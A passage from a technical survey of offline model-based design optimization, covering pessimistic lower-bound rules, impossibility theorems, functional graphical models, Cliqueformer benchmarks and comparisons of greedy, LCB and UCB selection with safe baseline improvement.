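The probability that the true slope is positive depends only on u/v. With β = 2, the condition requires the designer to be at least 97.7% sure that quality increases in that direction. With β = 9.9, the value given earlier for a grid with ten settings, the chance of being wrong must be below about 2 × 10⁻²³.

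Methods that can keep testing designs require much less certainty. *Local Bayesian optimization via maximizing probability of descent* (2022) presents a search that moves in the direction most likely to improve the objective, which is not always the direction of steepest estimated slope. In its experiments, the search keeps moving until this probability falls below 65%, which corresponds to u/v of about 0.39. A 35% chance of moving the wrong way is acceptable because the next measurements can correct the mistake.

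The ratio u/v also doesn't determine how large the improvement is. In a minimization example from *GRAPE* (2026), with the signs reversed here for maximization, one direction has an estimated slope of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 0.2 with 0.1. The two slopes are equally likely to be positive, but the first is ten times as steep.

The condition u > βv concerns only designs close to r. The lower bound could decrease in every direction from r and still exceed f(r) elsewhere, for instance where other measurements show a steep trend. Additional exact measurements also help, because they never increase σ at any design, as *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) proves. A cluster of them around r would determine the slope there almost exactly.

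When measurements are noisy, σ(r) is above zero and the sharp peak at r becomes rounded. The design with the highest lower bound is then usually an unmeasured one near r. This design is not certified to improve on r, because its lower bound exceeds r's lower bound but may still be below r's true quality.

### Higher confidence leaves fewer designs

An unmeasured design x can beat r under the pessimistic rule only if

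(m(x) − f(r)) / σ(x) > β.

A higher confidence level requires a larger β, which increases the width b(x) = βσ(x). Some designs that passed the test then fail it, and none that failed before can pass.

Suppose a design has a single setting x and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Before any measurements, the quality at each setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer then measures the quality exactly at two settings, getting 0.5 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0. The estimated slope at x = 0 is 0.76, which is 2.2 times its standard deviation of 0.35. The table gives the settings above zero whose lower bound exceeds the best measurement, 1.

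| β | Confidence for a single design | Settings that can win | Highest lower bound minus f(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | none | up to 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 68% | up to 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 95% | up to 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 2.3 | 98% | none | 0 |

At β = 2, the pessimistic rule selects a point outside the data, but only at x = 0.018, for a gain of 0.0006. Even this gain is guaranteed only with the stated probability under the model, because a Gaussian process does not rule out a function that starts decreasing immediately outside the data.

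Covering many candidates raises β further. In the earlier calculation, making the intervals hold simultaneously took about 3.5 standard errors for 100 designs and 5.5 for a million. With either value, no design beats r in this example. Higher confidence makes the guarantee more likely to hold but also weaker, because the theorem's limit on the shortfall, 2b(x), grows for every unmeasured comparator.

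### Limits that apply to every method

The Lipschitz argument rules out certified gains for every method, and Balkanski and colleagues show that even knowing much more about f may not be enough to do better. They call a class of objectives α-optimizable from samples if some method can, with high probability, find a design with at least α times the best possible quality. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with the problem's size, but the samples are exact and the method can use unlimited computing time.

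Their main example is coverage. Suppose a designer must choose k of n possible sites for sensors, and quality is the total area the sensors cover, counting overlaps once. If the designer could test any set of sites, they could achieve at least 63% of the best possible area by repeatedly adding the site that increases the area most. A model can also learn from polynomially many samples to predict the area to within any fixed percentage for almost all new sets drawn from the same distribution.

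Even so, Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best area from such samples, whatever distribution they come from. For any ε > 0, no method can guarantee even a fraction of n^(−1/5+ε) for all large n. With n = 100,000 sites, n^(−1/5) is 0.1, but the theorem concerns the limit of large n and doesn't give an exact figure for any particular n.

The proof puts a small share of the sites into groups of k, one of which is much better than the others, and makes the rest "masking" sites. A small set almost always contains only a few sites from each group, and by construction a few sites from the good group cover exactly as much as a few from a bad one. A large set almost always contains enough masking sites to cover everything. The samples are therefore almost certain to be the same whichever group is good. Even a method that worked out all the groups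 from the data would have to guess which one to choose.

This result applies to many objectives, though not to additive ones. For the broader class of monotone objectives with diminishing returns, the best guarantee from samples is a fraction of about n^(−1/4) of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. Balkanski and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this guarantee, and half the time it simply returns the best sample of size k.

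Convexity doesn't help in general either, even though a convex function has no misleading local minima and is easy to minimize when a designer can test any point. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves that the number of samples needed for any useful approximation of the minimum can grow exponentially with the number of settings. This is true even of some convex functions that a model can learn to predict accurately on average.

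These theorems concern the worst objective in each class and don't establish what kind of accuracy would be enough. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the surrogate needs to be accurate only at the designs the optimizer evaluates during its search, but the accuracy there has to be high. If a surrogate for coverage is within 1% of the truth at all those designs, their formula for choosing 100 sites guarantees 31% of the largest area that 100 sites could cover, compared with 63% for exact values.

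An offline designer cannot directly check this condition, because the search may evaluate designs that nobody has measured. The impossibility theorem also implies that, for coverage, no training method can always make a surrogate's errors small enough to guarantee a constant fraction.

### Distance between the best designs and the data

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that offline optimization has an irreducible error that depends on how far the near-optimal designs are from the data. They measure ranking error, which is the probability that the surrogate fails to score a randomly chosen near-optimal design (one within ε of the best quality) higher than a randomly chosen design from the rest.

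Their theorem bounds this error, with high probability, by the ranking error on the training data, plus terms for the flexibility of the model and the finite sample, plus a constant times the sum of:

- the average distance from near-optimal designs to the region the data come from;
- a "calibration" term for the spread of the data within that region;
- a measure of how much the worse designs differ from those used in training.

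The theorem assumes that the ranking loss lies between 0 and 1, that a smoothed version of it changes at a limited rate as the designs change, and that the data come from a region of finite diameter. It also treats the two designs in a training pair as independent draws.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the ranking error stays large unless near-optimal designs lie close to the data, but the theorem doesn't prove this because it gives only an upper bound on the error. That bound stays high even if all the near-optimal designs are inside the data region, because the proof sets the calibration term equal to the region's diameter. Lyu and colleagues say that this term is typically small in practice, but the proof does not show it. The Lipschitz argument above does give a lower bound that grows with distance, though it applies to the worst-case loss of a chosen design and not to the ranking error.

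Even a low ranking error wouldn't guarantee a good choice. If one bad design gets the highest score, the ranking error barely changes, but greedy selection picks that design.

They tested the idea on the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem with three equally good optima. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of the designs and measured the ranking error within increasing distances of the data. The error increased with distance for all three training methods, including their own, which had the lowest error throughout. However, the distance limited only which worse designs were compared with a fixed set of near-optimal designs. The results support the general claim that rankings become less reliable away from the data, but they do not test the effect of moving the near-optimal designs.

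### Large gains are still possible

A certified gain of zero means only that some objective consistent with the data offers no gain. In the alloy example, that objective has a sharp peak at 500 °C and falls by 1 MPa for every degree on either side, which few metallurgists would expect. The best possible design is also very unlikely to be in the dataset already. For example, the measured variants of GFP are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and there is little reason to think the brightest is among them.

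In the Gaussian-process example, the greedy choice is x = 0.46, with a predicted quality of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.27. If the model is right, this design has about a 75% chance of beating the best measurement, with an expected gain of 0.18. The pessimistic rule with β = 2 rejects it because its lower bound is only 0.65, and selects a design almost identical to the best measured design.

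Benchmarks also show large gains without certificates. Lyu and colleagues compared seven recent methods on five tasks from Trabucco and colleagues' Design-Bench collection. Scores run from 0 for the worst design in a larger hidden dataset to 1 for the best.

| Task | Best design in the data | Lowest score of the seven methods | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
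| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.514 |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.811 | 0.988 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.611 | 0.686 |

On average over repeated runs, every method beat the best design in the data on every task. But each score is the true quality of the best of 128 proposals, so a designer would have to test all 128 to find it. The benchmark also makes improvement easier than it might be in practice, because it withholds the better designs from the training data. If a dataset contained the worst half of all designs, a single design picked at random would beat everything in it half the time, and the best of 128 random designs would almost certainly do so.

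## How known structure makes safe improvement possible

An additive model assumes that each part of a design contributes a fixed amount to quality, whatever the other parts are. A designer can then work out the quality of a new combination from measurements of its parts, and so can certify a gain over the best measured design. A limit on how fast quality changes could not certify any such gain. Trabucco and colleagues use additivity to explain how an offline method could beat its own dataset. In their example, f(x, y) = −x² − y², some designs in the data have a good x and others a good y, and plain gradient ascent on a surrogate finds a design with both.

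### Two changes tested separately

Suppose a designer is considering two changes to a product. Each adds e to quality, and they do not interact. The dataset has 25 measurements of the product with neither change, 25 with only the first, 25 with only the second, and none with both. All measurements have normal noise with standard deviation one.

Write m₀, m₁ and m₂ for the three averages, each of which has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Since m₂ − m₀ estimates what the second change adds, the prediction for "both" is

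m₁ + m₂ − m₀.

This sum contains three independent errors, so its standard error is √3 × 0.2 = 0.346, which is as precise as about eight direct measurements of "both". The feature-based coverage coefficient is 9 for "both" and 3 for each measured design. Without additivity, the coefficient for "both" would be infinite.

The table uses widths of two standard errors and supposes that the averages happen to equal the true values.

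| Design | True quality | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| First only | e | 0.2 | e − 0.4 |
| Second only | e | 0.2 | e − 0.4 |
| Both | 2e | 0.346 | 2e − 0.69 |

The pessimistic rule selects "both", a design that nobody has tested, when 2e − 0.69 exceeds e − 0.4, or when e is above about 0.29. Selection alone does not certify an improvement. The estimated gain of "both" over "first only" is m₂ − m₀, because m₁ cancels, and its standard error is √2 × 0.2 = 0.283. The gain is certified only when the estimate exceeds two standard errors, or about 0.57.

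If e is 0.4, for example, "both" has a lower bound of 0.11 and "first only" has a lower bound of 0, so the rule picks "both". But the interval for the gain runs from −0.17 to 0.97, so the new design could be slightly worse than the old one. This is consistent with the pessimistic theorem, which guarantees only that the shortfall against "first only" is at most 0.8.

With real readings, these thresholds apply to the estimated effects rather than to the true effect e. A true effect of 0.57 leads to a certified improvement over "first only" in about half of all datasets, and an effect of 0.93 does so in about 90%. The widths are also pointwise, so for all four intervals to hold together with 95% probability, the multiplier must be about 2.5 instead of 2, which raises both thresholds by a quarter. If the measurements were exact, every additive function that fits them would have the same value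 at "both", so the whole gain would be certified, however small.

The benefit grows with the number of changes. Suppose there are ten, and the dataset contains 25 measurements of the unchanged product and 25 of each product with a single change. These cover 11 of the 1,024 possible designs. If each change adds 0.6, the product with all ten has a certified gain of about 1.6 over a product with one, compared with 0.03 when there are only two changes. This assumes the designer planned to combine all ten before seeing the data. A designer who wants to pick freely among the 1,024 combinations needs intervals of about 4.1 standard errors, and each change must add about 0.86 before the full combination is certified.

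### A harmful interaction

Now suppose that the changes interfere, so that the quality of "both" is 2e − h. None of the 75 measurements involves both changes, so the data have the same distribution whatever h is. The additive model has three unknowns and fits the three averages perfectly, so there is no residual to reveal the interference.

When e = 1 and h = 3, the model predicts a quality of 2 for "both", with a lower bound of 1.31 and an apparently certified gain of 0.43 over "first only". The true quality is −1, which is worse than making no change. With 2,500 measurements of each design instead of 25, the lower bound rises to 1.93, but the true quality is still −1.

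A designer who knows that an interaction can reduce the outcome by at most h can subtract h from the lower bound for "both" to make it valid again. The gain is then certified once the estimated effect exceeds 0.57 + h. That limit has to come from knowledge of the product, and for many designs it may be large. For example, two mutations that are each harmless can together stop a protein from folding. In the GFP data, a small neural network predicted brightness much better than a sum of the mutations' separate effects.

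### Functional graphical models

Few objectives are fully additive, but in many of them each part may interact with only a few others. Kuba and colleagues describe such objectives with a functional graphical model (FGM). They call two settings functionally independent, given the rest, if f is the sum of one function that ignores the first setting and another that ignores the second. For a smooth f, this is equivalent to

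∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 at every design,

which means that changing one setting never alters the effect of the other.

An FGM is a graph with a node for each setting. It may leave out the edge between two settings only if they are functionally independent. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, and a maximal clique is one that cannot be enlarged. Kuba and colleagues prove that f is always a sum with one term for each maximal clique:

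f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K),

where xⱼ now stands for the settings in clique j. The proof treats exp(f) as an unnormalized probability density. Missing edges then become statements about conditional independence, a classic theorem by Hammersley and Clifford splits the density into a product over cliques, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The graph for the additive model of the two changes has two nodes and no edge. An interaction adds an edge between the nodes, which makes them a single clique.

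Cliques can also overlap. Kuba and colleagues use a chain of triangles, {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, in which neighbouring triangles share a setting. A designer cannot choose the best values for each triangle separately, because the first two triangles may favour different values of setting 2. But once setting 2 is fixed, the settings on either side can be optimized separately, so an optimizer can work along the chain and keep the best partial design for each value of the shared setting.

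Kuba and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning has a similar structure. The total reward is a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the state and action at that step. Unlike in design optimization, the learner controls the actions but not the states.

### The regret theorem

The method that Kuba and colleagues analyse fits a sum of clique functions by least squares and makes the greedy choice. Let μⱼ(xⱼ) be the probability that the settings in clique j take the values xⱼ in the data, and let Fⱼ be the set of functions allowed for that clique. For discrete designs, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times

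√(1/(1 − σ)) × max over j and xⱼ of 1/μⱼ(xⱼ) × √(K Σⱼ log(|Fⱼ|/δ) / N).

In the factor that measures correlation, σ is the largest correlation in the data between functions of two different cliques. The maximum is the coverage term, which requires every combination of values within a clique to appear reasonably often in the data but does not require every complete design to appear. The last factor measures complexity and shrinks as the number of measurements N grows. The theorem assumes that the true clique functions belong to the sets Fⱼ, average zero over the data and lie between −1 and 1.

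In the proof, least squares first makes the average squared error of the whole sum small. If the cliques are not too strongly correlated, errors in different clique functions cannot cancel out across the dataset, so each function must be accurate on its own. The coverage term then limits how much larger each function's error can be at the chosen design than in the data.

In the two-change example, each change is present in a third of the measurements, so the coverage term is 3, although the density ratio of "both" is infinite. The correlation between the presence of one change and the presence of the other is −0.5, so the correlation factor is √2.

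For three or more cliques, however, the correlation factor is wrong. Suppose a design has three settings, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, and every measured design uses all three values in some order. Quality is either the sum of the settings or minus the sum. Every measured design then has zero quality, so both cases produce the same data, but the best design is (1, 1, 1) in the first case and (−1, −1, −1) in the second. Functions of any two settings have a correlation of at most 0.5, and the coverage term is 3, so the theorem implies that regret vanishes as data accumulate, which no method can achieve here.

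The proof bounds the errors of the clique functions two at a time, but in this example three errors cancel together. Replacing 1 − σ with 1 − (K − 1)σ fixes the step. That expression is zero in this example, so the corrected theorem gives no guarantee here. The correction changes nothing when there are two cliques or when the cliques are statistically independent in the data.

Structure helps most clearly when the data are independent. Suppose a design has d settings with k possible values each, and the data are uniformly random. The density ratio of every complete design is k^d. With an FGM, the coverage term is k^c, where c is the size of the largest clique. For a DNA sequence of ten letters, k is 4 and d is 10, so the ratio for complete designs is 4^10, or 1,048,576. If only neighbouring letters interact, the largest clique has two letters and the coverage term is 4^2, or 16.

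The number of parameters also falls, from 1,048,576 to at most 9 × 16 = 144, which is why statisticians have long used additive models. Kuba and colleagues stress that fewer parameters alone would not be enough, because the coverage term could still grow exponentially with the number of settings.

### Pessimism cannot supply missing coverage

Kuba and colleagues leave pessimism out of their method to make the effect of structure easier to see. They also explain why pessimism alone could not achieve the same result. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the best design, but under uniform data every design has the same coverage coefficient, k to the power d, so covering the best one is no easier than covering them all. An FGM lowers the best design's coefficient.

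Pessimism is still useful when some parts have much less data than others. Suppose the designer in the earlier example also has a single measurement of a third change, which actually reduces quality by 1. Its estimated effect has a standard error of 1.02, so it looks beneficial in about 16% of datasets, and the greedy rule includes it in those datasets. Adding it to "both" would raise the width from 0.69 to 2.23. The pessimistic rule therefore ranks all three changes above "both" only if the third's estimated effect exceeds 1.53, which happens in less than 1% of datasets.

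### Experiments with a known graph

In the simplest test by Kuba and colleagues, each setting is 0 or 1, the settings form a ring, and quality is the number of neighbouring pairs in which both settings are 1. The data are designs drawn uniformly at random. With 30 settings, the best design (all ones) would appear about once in a billion random designs, but any given neighbouring pair is all ones in a quarter of them. Over 50 runs, the method that was given the ring structure had almost no regret as the number of settings grew, while the regret from returning the best measured design rose steeply.

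A harder test used a sum of smooth bumps, each depending on one clique. Kuba and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network and one built as a sum over the true cliques, then ran gradient ascent on both. The second network led to much better designs.

*Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Sotirov, Paine and colleagues, 2025) combines a known graph with a form of pessimism. Its surrogate is a quantum circuit, trained so that its predictions for designs found by gradient ascent do not rise far above its predictions for the data. The objective has three settings, two of which interact. In one version of the circuit, two-qubit gates connect only qubits in the same clique. Across 50 datasets of 30 points each, this version found designs that were better and further from the data than those from a generic circuit. Three settings are too few to show how the benefit grows with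 dimension.

The method had the correct graph in all these tests. The results confirm that structure helps when the designer knows it, but not that real objectives have a simple graph.

### Learning the graph from the same data

A designer who does not know the graph may try to estimate it. Kuba and colleagues do this with an identity for designs whose settings are independent standard normal variables:

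average of xᵢxⱼf(x) = average of ∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

If settings i and j do not interact, the right-hand side is zero, so the method calculates the average of xᵢxⱼy over the dataset and includes an edge between them only if this average differs significantly from zero. Real designs are rarely normally distributed, so the method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that converts designs into approximately normal codes and back, and then infers the graph from the codes.

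On synthetic problems with 11 to 41 dimensions, this gave better designs than the alternatives, including gradient ascent on the same kind of codes without a graph. The advantage grew with dimension and persisted when the underlying settings came from a mixture of two normal distributions. The objectives were again sums over triangles, so a simple graph existed, though not necessarily in the codes the autoencoder learned.

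A mixed derivative that averages zero does not rule out an interaction, a question Kuba and colleagues leave open. If f = x₁²x₂, the effect of x₂ depends on x₁, but the mixed derivative is 2x₁, which averages zero when x₁ has mean zero. More data would not help the test detect this edge.

The test's default is also wrong for a pessimistic method, because it assumes that two settings do not interact until the data show otherwise. With a small dataset, few interactions reach significance, so the graph has few edges and the resulting model covers more untested combinations. A designer with less data may therefore be more confident about designs far from the data.

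A further difficulty is that the graph depends on the choice of coordinates. Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2024), in *Cliqueformer*, prove that the same objective can have every possible edge in one set of normally distributed codes and none in another. In their example, exp((z₁ + … + z_d)/√d), all the settings interact. Rotating the axes so that the first new setting, v₁, equals that scaled sum turns the objective into exp(v₁), which involves only one setting. They conclude that the graph is not a fixed property of the objective that data could reveal. This applies when a method can choose its codes. If the coordinates are fixed, such as the positions in a protein, the objective has a definite graph, though the data may not be enough to find it.

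The Cliqueformer method therefore fixes the graph in advance and learns codes to suit it. An encoder converts a design into overlapping groups of numbers, a separate function scores each group, and the average score predicts the design's quality. A training penalty keeps the numbers in each group close to a standard normal distribution, so that the data cover each group broadly. The optimizer then improves the codes by gradient ascent while pulling them back towards the origin, where data are densest, and a decoder turns the improved codes into designs.

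In one experiment that hid the true graph, a model with an imposed graph fitted the data only slightly better than one without, but led to much better designs. Fit is therefore a poor guide to which structure will help. Cliqueformer tested different numbers of cliques and found that a single clique did poorly, as did too many, which oversimplified the objective. This comparison relied on the scores of the new designs, which an offline designer would not have.

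### Benchmark results

The Cliqueformer comparison covered eight tasks. Each method proposed 1,000 designs and was scored on the average of its best ten, on a scale where 0 is the worst training design and 1 is the best. Cliqueformer averaged 1.36 and the next best method averaged 1.07, but results varied widely between tasks.

Four of the tasks were synthetic problems whose objectives are sums over small cliques. On these, returning the best training design would have scored 1. Cliqueformer scored 0.64 to 0.66, and no method scored above 0.74.

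On the other four tasks, it scored between 1.43 and 3.15. It had the highest score on two of them, tied for the highest on an eight-letter DNA task, and came a close third on the last. The DNA task's scores are real measurements, but its training data exclude the best fifth of sequences, so about 200 of 1,000 randomly picked sequences would score above 1. The scores on the other three tasks came from models trained on data. One of these tasks was Superconductor, which *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) leaves out because earlier work had found its scoring model inaccurate and noisy.

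Qian and colleagues include the original FGM method in a comparison of 25 methods on Design-Bench, using figures from an earlier study. The scores mean the same as in the previous Design-Bench table.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.944 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.481 |
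| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.811 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.611 |

FGM beat the best design in the data on every task, while plain gradient ascent fell short of that design on both robot tasks. But gradient ascent beat FGM on the other three tasks and had a better average rank, 12.0 compared with 14.2. The DNA results are the most disappointing, because short sequences seem likely to have local interactions. The comparison does not show whether FGM found a poor graph or whether these objectives have no useful one.

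### The cost of a missing edge

Including an unnecessary edge in the graph is safer than leaving out a necessary one. A graph with unnecessary edges is still a valid FGM, because any function of a small clique is also a function of any larger clique that contains it, so the only harm is worse coverage. A missing edge can make the bounds false, especially for new combinations, which are the reason for using the graph.

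Kuba and colleagues assume that the graph and the function classes are correct, and add that the theorem could easily account for some error. That is true if the designer knows how large the error can be at every design, but knowing its average size in the data is not enough. In the two-change example, the interaction does not affect any measurement, so the additive model's average error in the data is zero apart from noise. The favourable coverage term of 3 applies only to errors that are sums over the cliques. An interaction is not such a sum, so the density ratio of the complete design applies instead, which is infinite.

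The earlier bound for a slightly wrong linear model, ε₀(1 + √C(x)), shows how a small error in the model can become a larger error in a prediction. With an interaction of h = 3, the best additive function is within ε₀ = 0.75 of the truth at all four designs. The coefficient C(x) for "both" is 9, so the bound is 0.75 × (1 + 3) = 3, which is exactly the error in the prediction for "both".

A cautious designer could calculate a lower bound under every graph that the data have not ruled out and use the lowest. The data cannot rule out the edge between the two changes. With that edge, "both" has no finite lower bound, so the pessimistic rule selects a measured design instead. The certified gain in this example therefore comes entirely from what the designer already knew about the product.

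Measurements of combinations can provide some of that knowledge. With 25 measurements of "both", the estimated interaction m₁₂ − m₁ − m₂ + m₀ (where m₁₂ is the new average) has a standard error of 0.4. But by then the designer has tested "both" and no longer needs the model to predict it. The test is more useful when there are many changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and if 15 of these show no sign of interaction, the other 30 may not interact either. To conclude this, the designer must assume that the untested pairs resemble the tested ones. Even after testing every pair, the designer would need a similar assumption to rule out the 120 possible three-way interactions.

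## Whether maximizing the lower bound is the right rule

The pessimistic theorem limits how far the design with the highest lower bound can fall short of a comparator, but it does not show that a designer should choose that design. Other rules also have guarantees, and a designer may care about something other than the shortfall against a well-covered comparator.

### Equal worst cases

Xiao and colleagues compared the greedy, LCB and UCB rules on k options whose true qualities lie between 0 and 1. They held the number of measurements of each option fixed and asked how large each rule's average regret could be for any possible set of true qualities. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller largest possible average regret.

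Let bᵢ be the bandit width from earlier, √(2 log(k/δ)/nᵢ), and let n_min be the smallest number of measurements of any option. For a suitable δ, every rule that adds between −bᵢ and +bᵢ to each average before picking the highest has an average regret of at most

12 √(log(k/δ) / n_min).

No rule can guarantee regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

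Suppose one option has a single measurement and the others have thousands. That option could be the best or the worst on the list, so a rule can lose heavily either by avoiding it or by favouring it. In protein design, most candidates have no measurements at all. If the designer assumes no link between sequences, the worst-case loss is close to the whole range of quality under every rule, so comparing worst cases gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

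### What each rule needs from the data

The rules behave very differently on particular problems. The options are numbered from best to worst, and Δᵢ is the gap in true quality between the best option and option i. Xiao and colleagues bound the average regret of each rule by the amount in the table plus δ. The bounds hold for every i, so the i with the smallest value gives the tightest bound.

| Rule | Bound on average regret |
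|---|---|
| LCB | Δᵢ + 2bᵢ |
| Greedy | Δᵢ + bᵢ + the largest width among options worse than i |
| UCB | Δᵢ + twice the largest width among options worse than i |

The LCB rule needs one good option with many measurements. The UCB rule works by eliminating poor options, so it needs many measurements of every option worse than some good one, but only a few of the good one itself. The greedy rule needs many measurements of both the good option and every option worse than it.

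Simulations with 100 options confirmed this pattern. True qualities ran from 1 to about 0 in equal steps, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the four ways of dividing the measurements, with the counts for a dataset of 100,000.

| Options singled out | Measurements of each | Measurements of each other option | Rule with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | 30,000 | 707 | LCB |
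| The tenth best | 30,000 | 707 | LCB |
| The best | 10 | 1,010 | UCB |
| The ten best | 10 | 1,110 | UCB |

Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to expect the first kind of dataset more often. Suppose a random subset of the options has unlimited measurements and the rest have one each. The LCB bound is then lower than the UCB bound unless the well-measured options are exactly the worst ones, which happens with probability at most 1/k. In simulations with two options, LCB and UCB each did best on half of the problems, but with 20 options, LCB did best of the three rules on nearly all problems.

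This argument assumes that the choice of what to measure is unrelated to quality. Engineers usually measure designs they expect to work, which helps the LCB rule. Design benchmarks instead withhold the best designs, which would help the UCB rule only if the data also ruled out the poor ones. A protein dataset leaves almost all of the poor designs untested, so without a model that links sequences, the UCB rule would pick more or less at random among the untested designs.

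### No rule is best on every problem

A stricter standard than the worst case requires a rule to come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. Some rules meet such a standard for bandits in which the learner can keep testing, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does for a fixed dataset, even with two options.

Suppose the true values of two options differ by three standard errors of the difference between their averages. The greedy rule picks the worse option 0.13% of the time, whichever option is better. Another rule picks option 2 only if its average is ahead by more than 1.5 standard errors. Compared with the greedy rule, it errs about 400 times less often if option 1 is better and about 50 times more often if option 2 is better. Both rules are reasonable by the minimax standard, but no single rule can match the better one in both cases. With enough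 data for the true difference to equal six standard errors, the factor of 400 becomes about 30,000, and it grows without limit as more data are added.

The arbitrarily larger regret that Xiao and colleagues describe is unlimited only as a ratio. In the example, the biased rule's regret is at most 7% of the gap between the options, and the greedy rule's is 0.13% of it. The theorem rules out a universally best rule, but it doesn't show that a poor choice between reasonable rules must add much regret.

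### The criterion that favours pessimism

Pessimism does have an advantage if regret is divided by a particular measure of the problem's difficulty. Xiao and colleagues define difficulty as the error in estimating the best option's quality when that option's identity is already known. This error is roughly 1/√n*, where n* is the number of measurements of the best option. On every problem, the LCB rule's regret is at most a logarithmic factor times this error.

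The greedy and UCB rules have no such bound. Suppose the best option is 0.1 better than its only rival, which has a single measurement. As the best option is measured more times, the error in its estimate shrinks towards zero, but the average regret of both rules stays above 0.04.

This reconciles the minimax result with the claim by Jin and colleagues that pessimism is optimal. Their lower bound divides regret by the best policy's width, so it also compares regret with difficulty. Suppose one option has 10,000 measurements and another has one. In the plain worst case, a pessimistic rule's loss when the second option is best counts as much as a greedy rule's loss when the first is best. Dividing each loss by the best option's width makes the pessimistic rule's loss count for about a hundredth as much as the greedy rule's.

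Under this criterion, a large regret is acceptable when the best option has few measurements, as is usual in design. One could equally divide regret by the largest width among the inferior options. The UCB bound shows that optimism would then do well, while pessimism would fail whenever the best option had one measurement and its rivals had many. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the data to include a good design with a small width.

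Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, conclude from these results that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimization. Their own work shows a benefit of pessimism in a problem where a learner repeatedly picks an action but sees only the reward of another action, which a fixed behaviour policy picks at random. The usual estimate divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it. The pessimistic version adds a small constant to that probability, which lowers the estimates, most of all for rarely observed actions. With suitable tuning, the regret against any one action then grows like the square root of 1/μ, where μ is the probability that the behaviour policy picks that action. Without the added constant, the standard analysis uses the rarest action's probability for every comparison. This is again the difference between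 single-policy and all-policy coverage.

### Four criteria applied to two options

Suppose the data place the quality of option 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and that of option 2 between 0.3 and 1.0, and every combination of values is possible.

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value (higher is better) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
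| Midpoint of the interval (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Worst-case gain over option 1 (higher is better) | 0 | −0.3 | 1 |

The pessimistic rule ranks options by their worst-case value. Worst-case regret is the most that the chosen option could fall short of the other. It is 0.6 for option 1, which could be 0.4 while option 2 is 1.0, and 0.3 for option 2, which could be 0.3 while option 1 is 0.6. The midpoint is an option's average quality if the designer considers all values in each interval equally likely, and option 2 then has a 71% chance of being better. The worst-case gain compares each option with one that the designer already uses. If that were option 2, the table's last row would favour keeping it, since option 1 could be 0.6 worse.

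The disagreement between worst-case value and worst-case regret depends on there being so few options. If a third option has the same interval as option 2, choosing option 2 risks a regret of 0.7, because option 3 could be 1.0 while option 2 is 0.3. Option 1 still risks only 0.6, so both criteria now choose it. With independent intervals, the option with the lowest worst-case regret is always the one with the highest lower end or the one with the highest upper end. When several untested designs share nearly the same upper end, choosing one still leaves the risk that another is much better, so worst-case regret usually agrees with pessimism.

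Randomizing can also reduce worst-case regret. With the original two options, choosing option 1 a third of the time and option 2 otherwise limits the average regret to 0.2, compared with 0.3 for option 2 alone. The 0.2 is an average over the random draw, so a designer who makes only one object could still have a regret of 0.6.

### Maximizing the gain over a reference

The fourth criterion suits a designer who already has a working design r. It chooses the design with the highest certified gain over r,

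G(x) = min over h of [h(x) − h(r)],

where h again ranges over the functions that the data and assumptions allow, but r can be any design and not only the best measured one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, introduced the criterion for sequential decisions, and their safety proof is short. If s is the chosen design and the true f is among the allowed functions, then

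f(s) − f(r) ≥ G(s) ≥ G(r) = 0.

G(r) is zero because r has no gain over itself under any function. The chosen design is therefore never worse than the reference r, even if nobody has measured r. If no design has a positive certified gain, the designer keeps r.

The pessimistic rule has no such guarantee. If option 2 is the existing design, it switches to option 1, which could be 0.6 worse.

Subtracting one design's value from the other's inside the minimum matters when the same error affects both. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, an uncertain event has two possible results. In one, the old policy earns 10 and the new one earns 11; in the other, they earn −10 and −9. A test that compares the new policy's worst outcome, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, rejects the new policy even though it earns 1 more in either case.

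In a linear model, the standard error of an estimated gain, for noise with a standard deviation of one, is

√((φ(x) − φ(r))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − φ(r)) / N).

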